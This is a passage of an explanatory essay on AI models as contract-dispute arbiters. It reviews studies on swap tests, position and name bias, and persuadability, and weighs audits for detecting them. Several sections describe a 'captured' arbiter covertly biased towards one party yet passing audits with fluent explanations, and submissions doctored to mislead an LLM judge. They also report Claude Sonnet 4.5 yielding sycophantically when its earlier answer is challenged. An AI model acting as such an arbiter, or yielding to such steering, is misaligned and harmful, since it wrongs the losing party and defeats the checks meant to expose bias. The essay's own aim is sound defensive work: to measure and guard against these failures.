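In the bottom row, captured arbiters pass as often as fair ones, so the builder learns nothing from the audit. In the middle row, the audit exactly cancels the effect of losing on his trust in the arbiter. An audit's value depends on how often captured arbiters fail it, so an auditor who reports only that 95% of fair arbiters pass has left out the number the builder needs. The auditor could estimate that number by building some captured arbiters and counting how many the audit catches. But the count would overstate how well the audit works if the owner knew what it looked for. For example, a swap test that exchanges the parties' names might catch an arbiter that favours the owner's name, but miss one that responds to an odd phrase in the owner's documents.

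The same audit will not satisfy everyone. A builder who began 90% sure that the arbiter was captured would still be 64% sure after losing and seeing the arbiter pass the audit. A loss also raises suspicion more in a builder who thinks his case is strong. If he expects a fair arbiter to rule against him only 20% of the time, a loss raises his suspicion from 30% to 67%, and a passed audit lowers it only to about 18%. He may be overconfident about his case, but the audit cannot show whether he is.

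### Whether people feel fairly treated

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people feel that a procedure was fair, rather than whether they could check it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews this research. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker stressed that speaking gives people a chance to influence the result. Tom Tyler, Allan Lind and others found that people may value a say even when it has little effect on the decision, partly because it recognises them as members of the community. But they have to feel that someone has listened. Losers often want reasons more than winners do, and people accept specific reasons more readily than vague ones. Litigants who think the procedure was fair are more likely to accept the decision.

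Chen and colleagues tested how people judge an AI decider. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans one short story each about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average, while a hearing and understandable reasoning each added about 0.3 points.

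In the camera story, John and the shop accept the same principle, that a buyer should get a refund for a damaged camera. They also agree that a permanent smudge that discolours photos counts as damage. They disagree only about whether there is a smudge and whether the photos are discoloured. The human arbitrator scored 3.59 and the algorithm 3.24. Both were below the roughly 4.4 scored by the algorithm that sentenced John for manslaughter. Participants may have disliked the arbitration itself, which the shop had imposed in its terms of sale.

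The researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021 and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing and understandable reasoning again added about 0.3 points each, whether the decider was a human or an algorithm. An algorithm that offers both would therefore seem about as fair as a human who offers neither, but less fair than a human who offers both. The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%, while John's chance to voice his arguments explained only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not verify, but the results suggest that people might see AI deciders as fairer if they thought them more accurate.

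Most of these participants had never used a chatbot like today's, but newer research also finds a preference for humans. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan who should decide each of 46 disputes, on a scale from 1 ("definitely AI") to 4 ("definitely human"). Average scores ranged from 2.46 for a collision between drivers who ran a red light to 3.06 for a divorce. An online purchase that never arrived scored 2.54, and goods of lower quality than described scored 2.77. People were fairly open to AI in these commercial disputes but still leaned towards a human.

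Nobody in that study had lost a case, and losing seems to matter. *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which most of the 220 volunteers trusted the AI avatar that interviewed them, but those who did not get the job trusted it less. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* covers an experiment on redistributing money, in which people favoured an algorithm because they expected less bias, but were happier with decisions made by humans. The same could happen to the builder, who chooses the arbiter when he signs but finds out how he feels about it only after the ruling.

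Studies disagree about whether people who feel wronged are more lenient toward a machine than toward a person. Dolan's *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (2026) reports that, in experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair humans. But The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports that people accepted unfair offers more readily from an AI than from a person. Researchers may also be measuring different things. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all.

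Few of these experiments involve people in an actual argument. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) came closer by having 164 people each play the seller in a heated dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did. But the mediators did not issue rulings, so the experiment did not test whether a losing seller would accept one.

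### Feeling fairly treated by a captured arbiter

In the *Robot Court* experiments, participants' fairness ratings went up when they read a few sentences describing the reasoning as rigorous and easy to follow. They never saw any understandable reasoning themselves, and a captured arbiter could give the same description.

A newer experiment shows how this could hurt the losing side. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing an AI-assisted court case. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when participants learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. An explanation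 may spare everyone a pointless appeal if the arbiter was fair, but a loser who doesn't appeal a captured arbiter's ruling gives up one of the few ways to discover that it was captured.

In the Bayesian example, a polite hearing and a fluent explanation belong in the bottom row of the table, because captured arbiters can provide them as easily as fair ones. They should leave the builder's suspicion at 45%, even if they make him feel better.

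How fair a decision seems also depends on things unrelated to the decision. Cui and Yasseri (2026) had teams of three solve a puzzle, after which a manager gave one member a bonus. Players who missed out reacted more negatively when the manager was an AI presented as female, although the decision was identical. In the job interview experiment, people who resembled the avatar in skin colour or gender were, unexpectedly, more likely to feel unfairly treated. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in hiring. People viewed AI more favourably if they had first been asked to consider how biased human recruiters might be. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warned that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could dwell on human failings instead of showing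 that a particular system is fair.

Hearings and explanations can still help a loser check a ruling. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let litigants contest a decision: to correct errors and to respect their dignity. An explanation might show respect even if it were inaccurate, but it helps correct errors only if it includes claims the loser can check, such as the date the drawings arrived. An arbiter biased towards the owner would therefore be harder to catch if it left the facts alone and chose a convenient reading of "caused".

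## Testing whether names, order or advocacy change the ruling

The builder can test whether the arbiter picks whichever reading of "caused" suits the owner by swapping the two firms' names throughout the file and running the case again. If the arbiter found that the worker shortage at the builder's firm was "the real cause," it should find the same when the file attributes that shortage to the owner's firm.

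### What should not matter

An extraneous influence is anything that changes the ruling even though the shared principle does not make it relevant. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) divide a case into features that bear on the decision, such as the evidence, and features that do not, such as names. Under their invariance requirement, an arbiter *f* should give the same ruling on a case *x* and a version *x′* that differs only in irrelevant features, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*). The flip rate is the share of cases in which the ruling changes.

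The principle, not the equation, determines which features are irrelevant. Under "whoever causes a delay pays for it", the order in which the two sides missed their dates may well matter, but the order in which they filed their statements does not. A firm's size is also irrelevant, unless the contract requires more care from a large contractor.

An arbiter that always ruled for the claimant would meet this requirement, so the parties also need a test in which the ruling should change. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes one that keeps the facts fixed and swaps the rule. For example, a model decides whether some facts violate the right to private and family life, then whether the same facts violate the ban on torture. The builder and the owner could replace their principle with "the owner pays for every delay", then with "the builder pays for every delay", and check that the ruling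 changes to match.

### Running a swap test

A swap test runs the same case again with one irrelevant feature exchanged. For the parties' names, it could go like this:

1. The parties fix the principle, the model version, the settings and the instructions, and agree that names should not matter.
2. They collect some disputes and prepare two versions of each. The second version exchanges the names in every letterhead, email address and signature, but leaves each side's role and conduct alone.
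3. They run the original version twice and count how often the ruling changes although nothing else did.
4. They run the version with exchanged names and count how often a different role wins than in the first run.
5. They subtract the changes that came from mere repetition from the changes that came with the new names.
6. They check which firm gained from each change.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess. They call the excess a bias only if they can be fairly sure it is above 5 in 100. To test whether chance alone could explain an excess, they shuffle the labels marking which answers came from the repeated prompt and which from the altered one, then recalculate the excess, and they do this 10,000 times. If the alteration has no effect, the labels are interchangeable and the real excess should be similar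 to the shuffled ones.

A flip rate is easy to misread without the repeated runs. Basu and Chakraborty gave 11 models invented cases to decide, including loans, criminal sentences and job applications. Changing names or other signs of identity altered 2.2% of the decisions, changing a source's credentials altered 5.8%, and rephrasing the same statistic altered 5.0%. But changing only the punctuation or a single synonym also altered about 5%, so the average for names is no evidence of bias, and the other two averages are hardly above the noise. The exception was investment advice, where changing a source's credentials altered 22.6% of recommendations. Even that effect may be partly legitimate, because a reader who cannot check an analysis has some reason to care who wrote it.

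If half of the changes in the ruling help the builder and half help the owner, the arbiter is unstable, but if nearly all of them help the owner, the builder has evidence of bias.

### How many pairs?

If a swap changes a share *p* of rulings, the chance that *n* independent pairs show no change at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, 29 pairs show no change only 4.7% of the time, so they give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Rarer effects take far more work:

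| Share of rulings the swap changes | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Finding no changed rulings in 29 pairs is weak evidence that names don't affect the arbiter. An arbiter whose ruling depends on the names in 5% of cases would still pass that test 23% of the time.

A single changed ruling is weak evidence that a swap mattered, because the ruling might have changed on a rerun without the swap. Suppose two runs of the same case disagree 5% of the time, and an original and a swapped version disagree 10% of the time. The parties would then need about 435 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The pairs should also come from different disputes, since ten versions of one dispute provide less information than ten separate disputes.

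The builder cares most about his own case, and he can run it as often as he can afford. Suppose the model rules against him in 42 of 50 runs with the real names and in 30 of 50 with the names swapped. If the names made no difference, a gap that large would arise only about 1% of the time. Rerunning the one case is probably the more useful test after a ruling. Before the parties sign, they do not yet know what they will argue about, so the larger sample is more useful.

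### Exchanging the countries in a war

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, ran a large swap test on names that carry strong associations. They prepared 61 scenarios about war crimes, genocide, aggression, crimes against humanity and violations of maritime law. In one scenario, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. The forces are Russian and the victims Ukrainian in one version, and the other version swaps the nationalities. All other facts are the same, including the year, 2028.

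The study covered 32 pairs of countries. Half were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. The other half were controls, either real countries with no recent quarrel, such as France and Germany, or fictional ones, such as Valdoria and Kestran. Seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each answered 800 pairs of prompts, for a total of 5,600 pairs. The prompts asked them to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or argue for the target.

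Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each pair. It scored unevenness from 0 to 3 in each of five respects, for a total of 0 to 15: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of argument, the legal standards and the assignment of blame. Two human annotators, who scored 50 pairs without seeing the model's scores, agreed with it reasonably well on randomly chosen pairs and much less on the difficult ones.

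All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. Their average scores for the conflict and tension pairs ranged from 2.87 to 4.96 and were 0.50 to 2.11 points higher than their control scores.

Most of the unevenness, however, appeared even when the countries stayed in place. The researchers also took a sample of prompts and reworded only the opening sentence. For the conflict and tension scenarios in that sample, rewording alone produced a score of 2.54 and exchanging the countries produced 3.78, so the exchange added 1.24 points. Taken alone, the 3.78 would overstate the effect of the names about threefold. In the controls, the exchange added 0.57 points, which suggests that even harmless names have some effect.

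Some models treated the countries differently by refusing to discuss one of the two versions. In 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for one country but not the other, for instance by objecting that the events had not happened. Without the pairs in which it rejected a premise, its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Abboud and colleagues suspect that what such a model has learned about the real countries makes it treat one version as less plausible. An arbiter could do the same with firms. If the owner is known for late drawings, a model may give the builder's account more weight than the site diary justifies. This is an extraneous influence unless the parties agreed to let reputation count as evidence.

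The results may not carry over to an arbiter that works through a case at length, because the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to low where they couldn't. Most commercial parties resemble the controls more than they resemble Russia and Ukraine, but a state-owned company or a firm in the middle of a scandal might not.

### Sympathy and prestige

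Details other than names can also attract favour. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave short stories to five models from 2025, ten times each. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. A broken iPad is not evidence about Lucia's character, yet the models rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when she was the victim. The rise in a comparable study of people was 0.5. A model might similarly find the owner's account of the drawings more believable if the owner is the one who lost $60,000, though Liu did not test that.

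Prestige mostly had less effect on the models than on people. When an expert witness came from Yale instead of Ohio State, the models rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10 less likely, compared with 1.5 points in human studies. A doctor who stole from patients sometimes got a longer sentence than a receptionist who did the same and sometimes a slightly shorter one. But when a prestigious company discriminated against its employees, the models made it pay roughly one and a half to three times as much as an ordinary company. This may or may not be a bias, depending again on the principle the model was supposed to apply. Courts sometimes set damages partly to punish, and a sum that would punish a small firm may be too small to punish a large bank.

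Liu's averages are also rough, because ten runs are too few to even out such large variation. One model's awards against a company in the same kind of case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

### The better advocate

Whether the quality of an argument should affect the ruling is harder to decide than whether a name should. An arbiter has to consider the parties' arguments to give them a hearing, but one who always sided with the more skilful advocate would favour whoever could afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe this as a tension in the judicial role, since a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so".

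The researchers took 15 hard legal questions from appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, half for each side. In each trial, the researchers drew a question at random and gave each side an argument by a different advocate. They then gave the same file to 20 judges, which were models of various sizes and reasoning levels. Each advocate was equally likely to appear for either side, so it should have won half its trials if advocacy made no difference.

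Advocacy affected every judge. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more persuasive one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst between 63% and just over 90% of the time. For the largest commercial models, this range was about 66% to 79%.

These numbers may not be too high, because a better advocate may win by finding a better point, which hearings are meant to allow. To test whether content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, so content had some effect. They also asked two law graduates to compare arguments for the same side. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found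 it the least persuasive. The AI judges may have been reacting to something that trained lawyers do not value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard for assessing the AI judges.

A low persuadability score does not always mean that a judge is independent. Advocates swayed GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the smallest GPT-5 model tested, less than any other judge. Yet when it was given an argument for only one side, it abandoned its earlier answer about 80% of the time. It had probably resisted the better advocate because it could not identify which one was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, changed its answer in only about 10% of those one-sided trials, so its resistance looks more like independent judgment.

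Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% to 66% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training that rewards models for agreeing with users. An arbiter should therefore hear both sides in a fresh conversation, and neither party should be able to argue with it alone to get it to reconsider.

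Tone is easier to classify, since anger or cheerfulness doesn't show who caused a delay. Lukassen and colleagues tested tone on typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The models had to choose the better of two answers to a question. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased overall, but both kinds tended to fail on the same prompts.

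Parties can also write their submissions to steer a model rather than inform it. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) tested how much this could affect rulings under broad principles, using 168 invented advertisements for cryptoassets and two principles from the UK's financial regulator. One requires advertisements to be "fair, clear, and not misleading", and the other requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. A large language model judged 74% of ordinary cases correctly under the good-outcomes principle, but only 27% when the advertisements contained added wording designed to mislead the model. Under the other principle, its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. There were just 28 doctored advertisements, and Sarkar alone set the correct answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the two principles looked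 fairly similar on paper, and the results on ordinary cases did not reveal how much accuracy would differ between them on the doctored ones.

### Who speaks first

Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. They also measured how often each judge gave its usual answer to a question when it saw no arguments, which roughly indicates how much of the change was random.

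| Judge | New order changed the winner | Gave its usual answer without arguments | Identical runs would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 92% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 93% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 97% | 3–6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 94% | 6–11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 88% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | 28–40% |

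The last column is calculated from the one before it. A judge that gives its usual answer 97% of the time will disagree with itself in 3% of repeated pairs if the exceptions all fall on a few questions that it decides each way half the time, and in nearly 6% if they are spread evenly across questions. Order clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rulings changed at least three times as often as repetition would explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rulings may have changed no more than they would have in an identical rerun. The comparison is imperfect because the runs without arguments used a shorter prompt, and arguments could make a judge more or less consistent.

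A judge's verdicts can change with the order even if it favors neither the first side nor the second. Eight of the 20 judges had a statistically significant preference, three for the side they read about first and five for the other. GPT-5-nano had none, and its 58% is close to what coin tosses would produce. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that 50% is a useful dividing line because, under a simple model of random error, reversing the order cannot change more than half of the verdicts. A judge that always chose whoever came first would change all of them. One of the judges in that study, a Gemma model, changed 78.8%, as it would if it picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

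Position bias shrinks as models improve. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest of their eight judges and 12% to 15% from the more accurate MiniMax models. They conclude that stronger judges are less biased, but still biased. Lukassen and colleagues are more optimistic because they found that five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the order was reversed.

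The two results may differ because of the questions as well as the models. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark built to mislead judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for the typed decision models at least, irrelevant cues mostly changed verdicts the model had been unsure of. If that holds for arbiters, position bias will look negligible in easy cases but not in close ones, so the builder should not rely on a low average bias from a test in which one answer was plainly better.

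How a tester obtains the verdict also affects the result. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked at 924 pairs of answers for which a judge did not start its reply with a verdict. Reversing the order of the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts when they forced the judge to choose immediately, and 47.5% when they let it write its reply first. A swap test should therefore collect rulings the same way the real arbiter will give them.

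### What a bias bound guarantees

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for judges that give numerical scores. The method makes random, irrelevant changes, such as new formatting, and measures how far the scores typically move. It then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The guarantee is that a random change of the tested kind will move the adjusted scores by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. With τ at 0.5 and δ at 1%, the adjusted scores still correlated with the original rankings at between 0.61 and 0.99.

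This is of limited help to the builder. Suppose an arbiter scores his share of the blame from 0 to 10, and reformatting the file typically moves the score by 0.5. The method requires τ to be greater than Δ√(2/δ), where Δ is the typical movement (root mean square). With the same τ and δ, Δ has to be below about 0.035, so the method must shrink the spread of the scores to about 7% of the original. If the central value is 5, a score of 9 becomes about 5.3 and a score of 1 becomes about 4.7. The scores stay in the same order, which is enough for comparing chatbots. But if the score sets the builder's share of the $60,000, he will pay about half, whatever the evidence shows.

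If the arbiter instead rules against whoever has more than half of the blame, squeezing the scores does not help. A change of format that used to move the builder from 4.9 to 5.1 still moves him across the halfway mark, only by a smaller distance. The noise does not solve this either, because the proof limits how much noise is added and works with as little as one likes, so the guarantee comes from the squeezing.

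The guarantee also covers only one fixed set of cases and the kinds of change that someone tested, plus any unknown bias no larger than those. It applies to random changes, whereas an interested party would look for the most effective one. It assumes that the measured movement is the true one, but a small sample can underestimate it. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that they make no claim about accuracy.

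### Hiding names and reversing the order

The most obvious remedy for bias about names is to remove them. The builder and the owner can become Firm A and Firm B, but the rest of the file may still identify them. When Abboud and colleagues hid only the countries' names while checking their scoring, a model could still identify both countries in 45% of the cases about active conflicts and 43% of those about tensions. When they also removed leaders, capitals, nationalities and telltale places, the model could identify both in about 10% of cases.

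In a construction file, too, the site address, project size and opening date may be enough to identify a well-known owner. The parties can delete the address, but the arbiter may need the project's size to decide whether a missing crew would have delayed it. The parties can at least ask the model to identify them and check how often it is right.

The replacement labels can also affect the ruling. One model in *Poli-Bias* was biased between the labels "Country X" and "Country Y". So the parties would have to run the case a second time with Firm A and Firm B swapped.

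Basu and Chakraborty suggest having the model extract only the relevant facts and a simple program apply a fixed rule to them. This reduced the flip rate for seven of the nine models, in one case from 5.5% to zero. But for GPT-5.2 the rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently. The approach also needs a rule that a program can apply. "The side that first misses a scheduled date pays" would work, but for "whoever causes a delay pays", someone would first have to decide how the program should handle overlapping causes.

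To reduce the effect of advocacy, both sides could use the same model to turn their points into submissions of the same length and tone. This would remove much of the advantage of polished writing, though a party with a better lawyer would still bring better points.

The parties can guard against position bias by running the case in both orders and accepting the ruling only if it is the same each time. Running it more times in a single order would not do the same job, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five votes from a small model instead of one vote, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

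If reversing the order changes the ruling, it seems right to treat the result as a tie. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were correct 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the one given in the original order was correct 47% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Even 60% to 69% is not high, so a ruling that stays the same in both orders can still be wrong.

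The parties need to agree in advance what happens after a tie. The claimant could lose, as under an ordinary burden of proof, the parties could split the $60,000, or a human could decide. A tie means only that the arbiter could not settle the case, so an equal split should not be read as a finding of equal blame. The choice also affects how people argue. If the parties split the loss after a tie, a builder who expects to bear all of it gains $30,000 by making the case confusing enough for the arbiter to contradict itself. Sending ties to a human arbitrator at shared expense would weaken that incentive, but a builder with a hopeless case might still prefer the second chance.

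## How the choice of model can decide the case

A disposition is a model's general tendency to favour one role, such as claimant or respondent, whoever fills it. It can arise when a model keeps filling the same kind of gap in favour of the same role. An arbiter with a disposition towards the owner's role can favour the owner and still pass every test in which the parties' names are swapped.

Suppose the records do not show whether the missing workers could have done anything without the drawings, and the arbiter makes claimants prove every part of their case. The owner loses if it has paid the builder in full and sues to recover $60,000, but the builder loses if the owner has withheld the $60,000 and the builder sues for it. Although the delay is the same in both cases, the ruling depends on who held the money when the dispute began, and exchanging the firms' names would not reveal this.

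Models can agree on the facts and the arithmetic and still favor different outcomes. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five AI systems from 2025, which gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when damages would fully compensate the other side. All the models correctly worked out when breaking the contract would pay. GPT-5 then recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether a contract is a promise to keep or a choice between performing and paying, and the models' advice divides along similar lines. The study tested recommendations rather than rulings, and it is a working paper from Filevine, a legal software company.

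### Ninety-nine complaints against Lemon

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment on actual disputes. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros, where a randomly selected panel of online jurors decides them. Researchers gave AI models 99 of these complaints, which concerned unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. The models received the same instruction files, process and decision rules as the human jurors.

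| Model | Rulings for the customer | Rulings for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 cases. Of the 11 rulings that changed, ten moved from the customer to Lemon and one moved the other way. Rerunning a single version would, on average, move equal numbers of rulings in each direction. If the changes were due only to chance, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

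ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 both ruled for Lemon most of the time, so the article's claim that different models can have "opposite leanings" is a little strong. The totals imply that both models ruled for Lemon in at least 82 cases. They also imply that the models disagreed in at least 11, and for those customers the choice of model decided the case.

Lemon's high success rate is not suspicious in itself. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, reports that the scheme is mainly for claims of up to $100 and that customers can go to Kleros after Lemon has turned them down, so Lemon had presumably already paid many of the customers with obviously valid claims.

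The article's three authors have an interest in Kleros's success. Federico Ast founded and runs the company, William George is its director of research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros also advertises Lemon as a business customer. The company sells decisions by panels, and the article recommends panels over single models. The authors have published their data, however, so others can check the counts.

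They also report that Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT 5.5 to the human jurors' results. This does not show that Opus 4.7 was right, because the jurors may have been too generous to customers, and two deciders can each find for 14 customers without choosing the same 14.

### A $60 charge on a dormant card

Ast, George and Dean read the models' reasoning in the cases that changed and concluded that Opus 4.8 applied a stricter burden of proof, requiring claimants to prove their case from the documents submitted. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 to an online payment processor. The card had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication records linking the customer to the payment.

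Opus 4.7 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to meet their own burden of proof. The money had gone to a legitimate processor, which Opus 4.8 judged more consistent with a data breach at another company than with a proven failure by Lemon.

Both versions worked from the same facts, but they differed over who loses when nobody can show who made the payment, and apparently also over what the customer had to prove. A thief who got her card details from a data breach at another company would still have made the payment without her permission. So the data breach theory helps her if she has to prove only that she did not approve the payment, but it defeats her claim if she has to prove that Lemon did something wrong.

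Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour. This is harder to defend than asking claimants for proof, because courts in many legal systems read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them. The authors say the same strict logic explains the one case that moved towards the customer. But their account relies on the reasons the models gave, which may not be what produced the rulings.

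### New versions of the same model

Larger changes between versions have appeared in other kinds of judging. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the same instructions. The share of papers that got an accepting score was 82% with Opus 4.6, 46% with Opus 4.7 and 54% with Opus 4.8, but only 17% with Opus 5 and 12% with Opus 5.5. Human reviewers were on the accept side 31% of the time. Random variation explains little of this, since rerunning Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 changed the result for only one paper with each model.

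The versions still ranked papers fairly similarly. On another 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Much of the difference was therefore in how good a paper had to be to get accepted, which resembles a difference over how much a claimant has to prove.

Newer models can be stricter or more lenient than the ones they replace, so a claimant can't count on getting a more lenient arbiter by asking for an older model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three mid-sized open-weight models that scored research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The newer Gemma was stricter on proposals chosen as test cases, but not clearly so on the wider set. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score,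 so it had nearly stopped distinguishing between them. Giving both versions of a model identical facts hardly narrowed the gap between them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) likewise found that five updates to models that graded essays did not consistently make them stricter or more lenient.

A version's leaning in one kind of case may not carry over to another. The update from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made rulings harsher on Lemon's customers but, if anything, made the reviews of papers more lenient.

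### Is a disposition a bias?

The effect of model choice is arguably a bias, because a party who knows how each model tends to rule can often choose the winner by choosing the model. On these 99 complaints, switching from Opus 4.7 to ChatGPT 5.5 would have given Lemon 11 fewer losses under the same rules and evidence. The same shift in the odds on a $60,000 dispute would be worth about $6,700 to the side it helped. Nothing in the shared principle makes the model's name relevant, so its effect on the ruling fits the definition of an extraneous influence.

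The counterargument is that any decider needs some burden of proof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that courts rely on one whenever the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, because they cannot leave the case undecided. A judge is not considered biased for making claimants prove their claims, and an arbiter that demands the same proof from builders and owners treats them alike.

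This defence works better for the builder and the owner than for Lemon's customers. When the builder and the owner sign, neither knows who will hold the money if they have a dispute, so a strict burden could help either of them. In Lemon's scheme the customer always brings the claim, so a model that tends to rule against claimants will tend to rule against customers. Lemon can foresee this when it chooses or approves a model.

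So a disposition by itself seems to be more a gap in the principle than favouritism. The model fills that gap without the parties' input. The disposition becomes unfair if only one side knows how the model will fill the gap, or if one side chooses the model alone.

### Writing the burden of proof into the principle

The parties can fill the gap themselves. The builder and the owner could add two sentences to their contract: "The side claiming money must show that the other side's failure more likely than not delayed completion. If a side did not keep a record this contract requires, the arbiter will assume the record would have hurt that side's case." Lemon's rules could say that Lemon bears a disputed charge unless Lemon shows that the customer approved it. Opus 4.8 had already called Lemon's defence weak, so under that rule it would probably have ruled for the customer with the dormant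 card, as Opus 4.7 did.

However, a model may not apply the written standard as the parties intended. Guo told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and asked them to give accepting scores to roughly the top 30%. Opus 5.5 still gave accepting scores to 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, so the gap between them widened. This instruction may be harder to follow than a burden of proof, because a model that sees one paper at a time cannot compare it with the others. But Rizner also found that telling models to act as the client's attorney could move them in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often.

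A written burden also cannot control which weaknesses a model finds in the evidence. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then had each version rate papers from the remaining criticisms alone. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer version's lowered the share of papers rated "accept" by an average of 35 percentage points. When Guo had the criticisms rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked a sample of the weaknesses against the papers and found support for more than 80% of those from each version. An arbiter that finds twice as many weaknesses in a claimant's evidence will call it inconclusive more often, even if it applies the written burden correctly.

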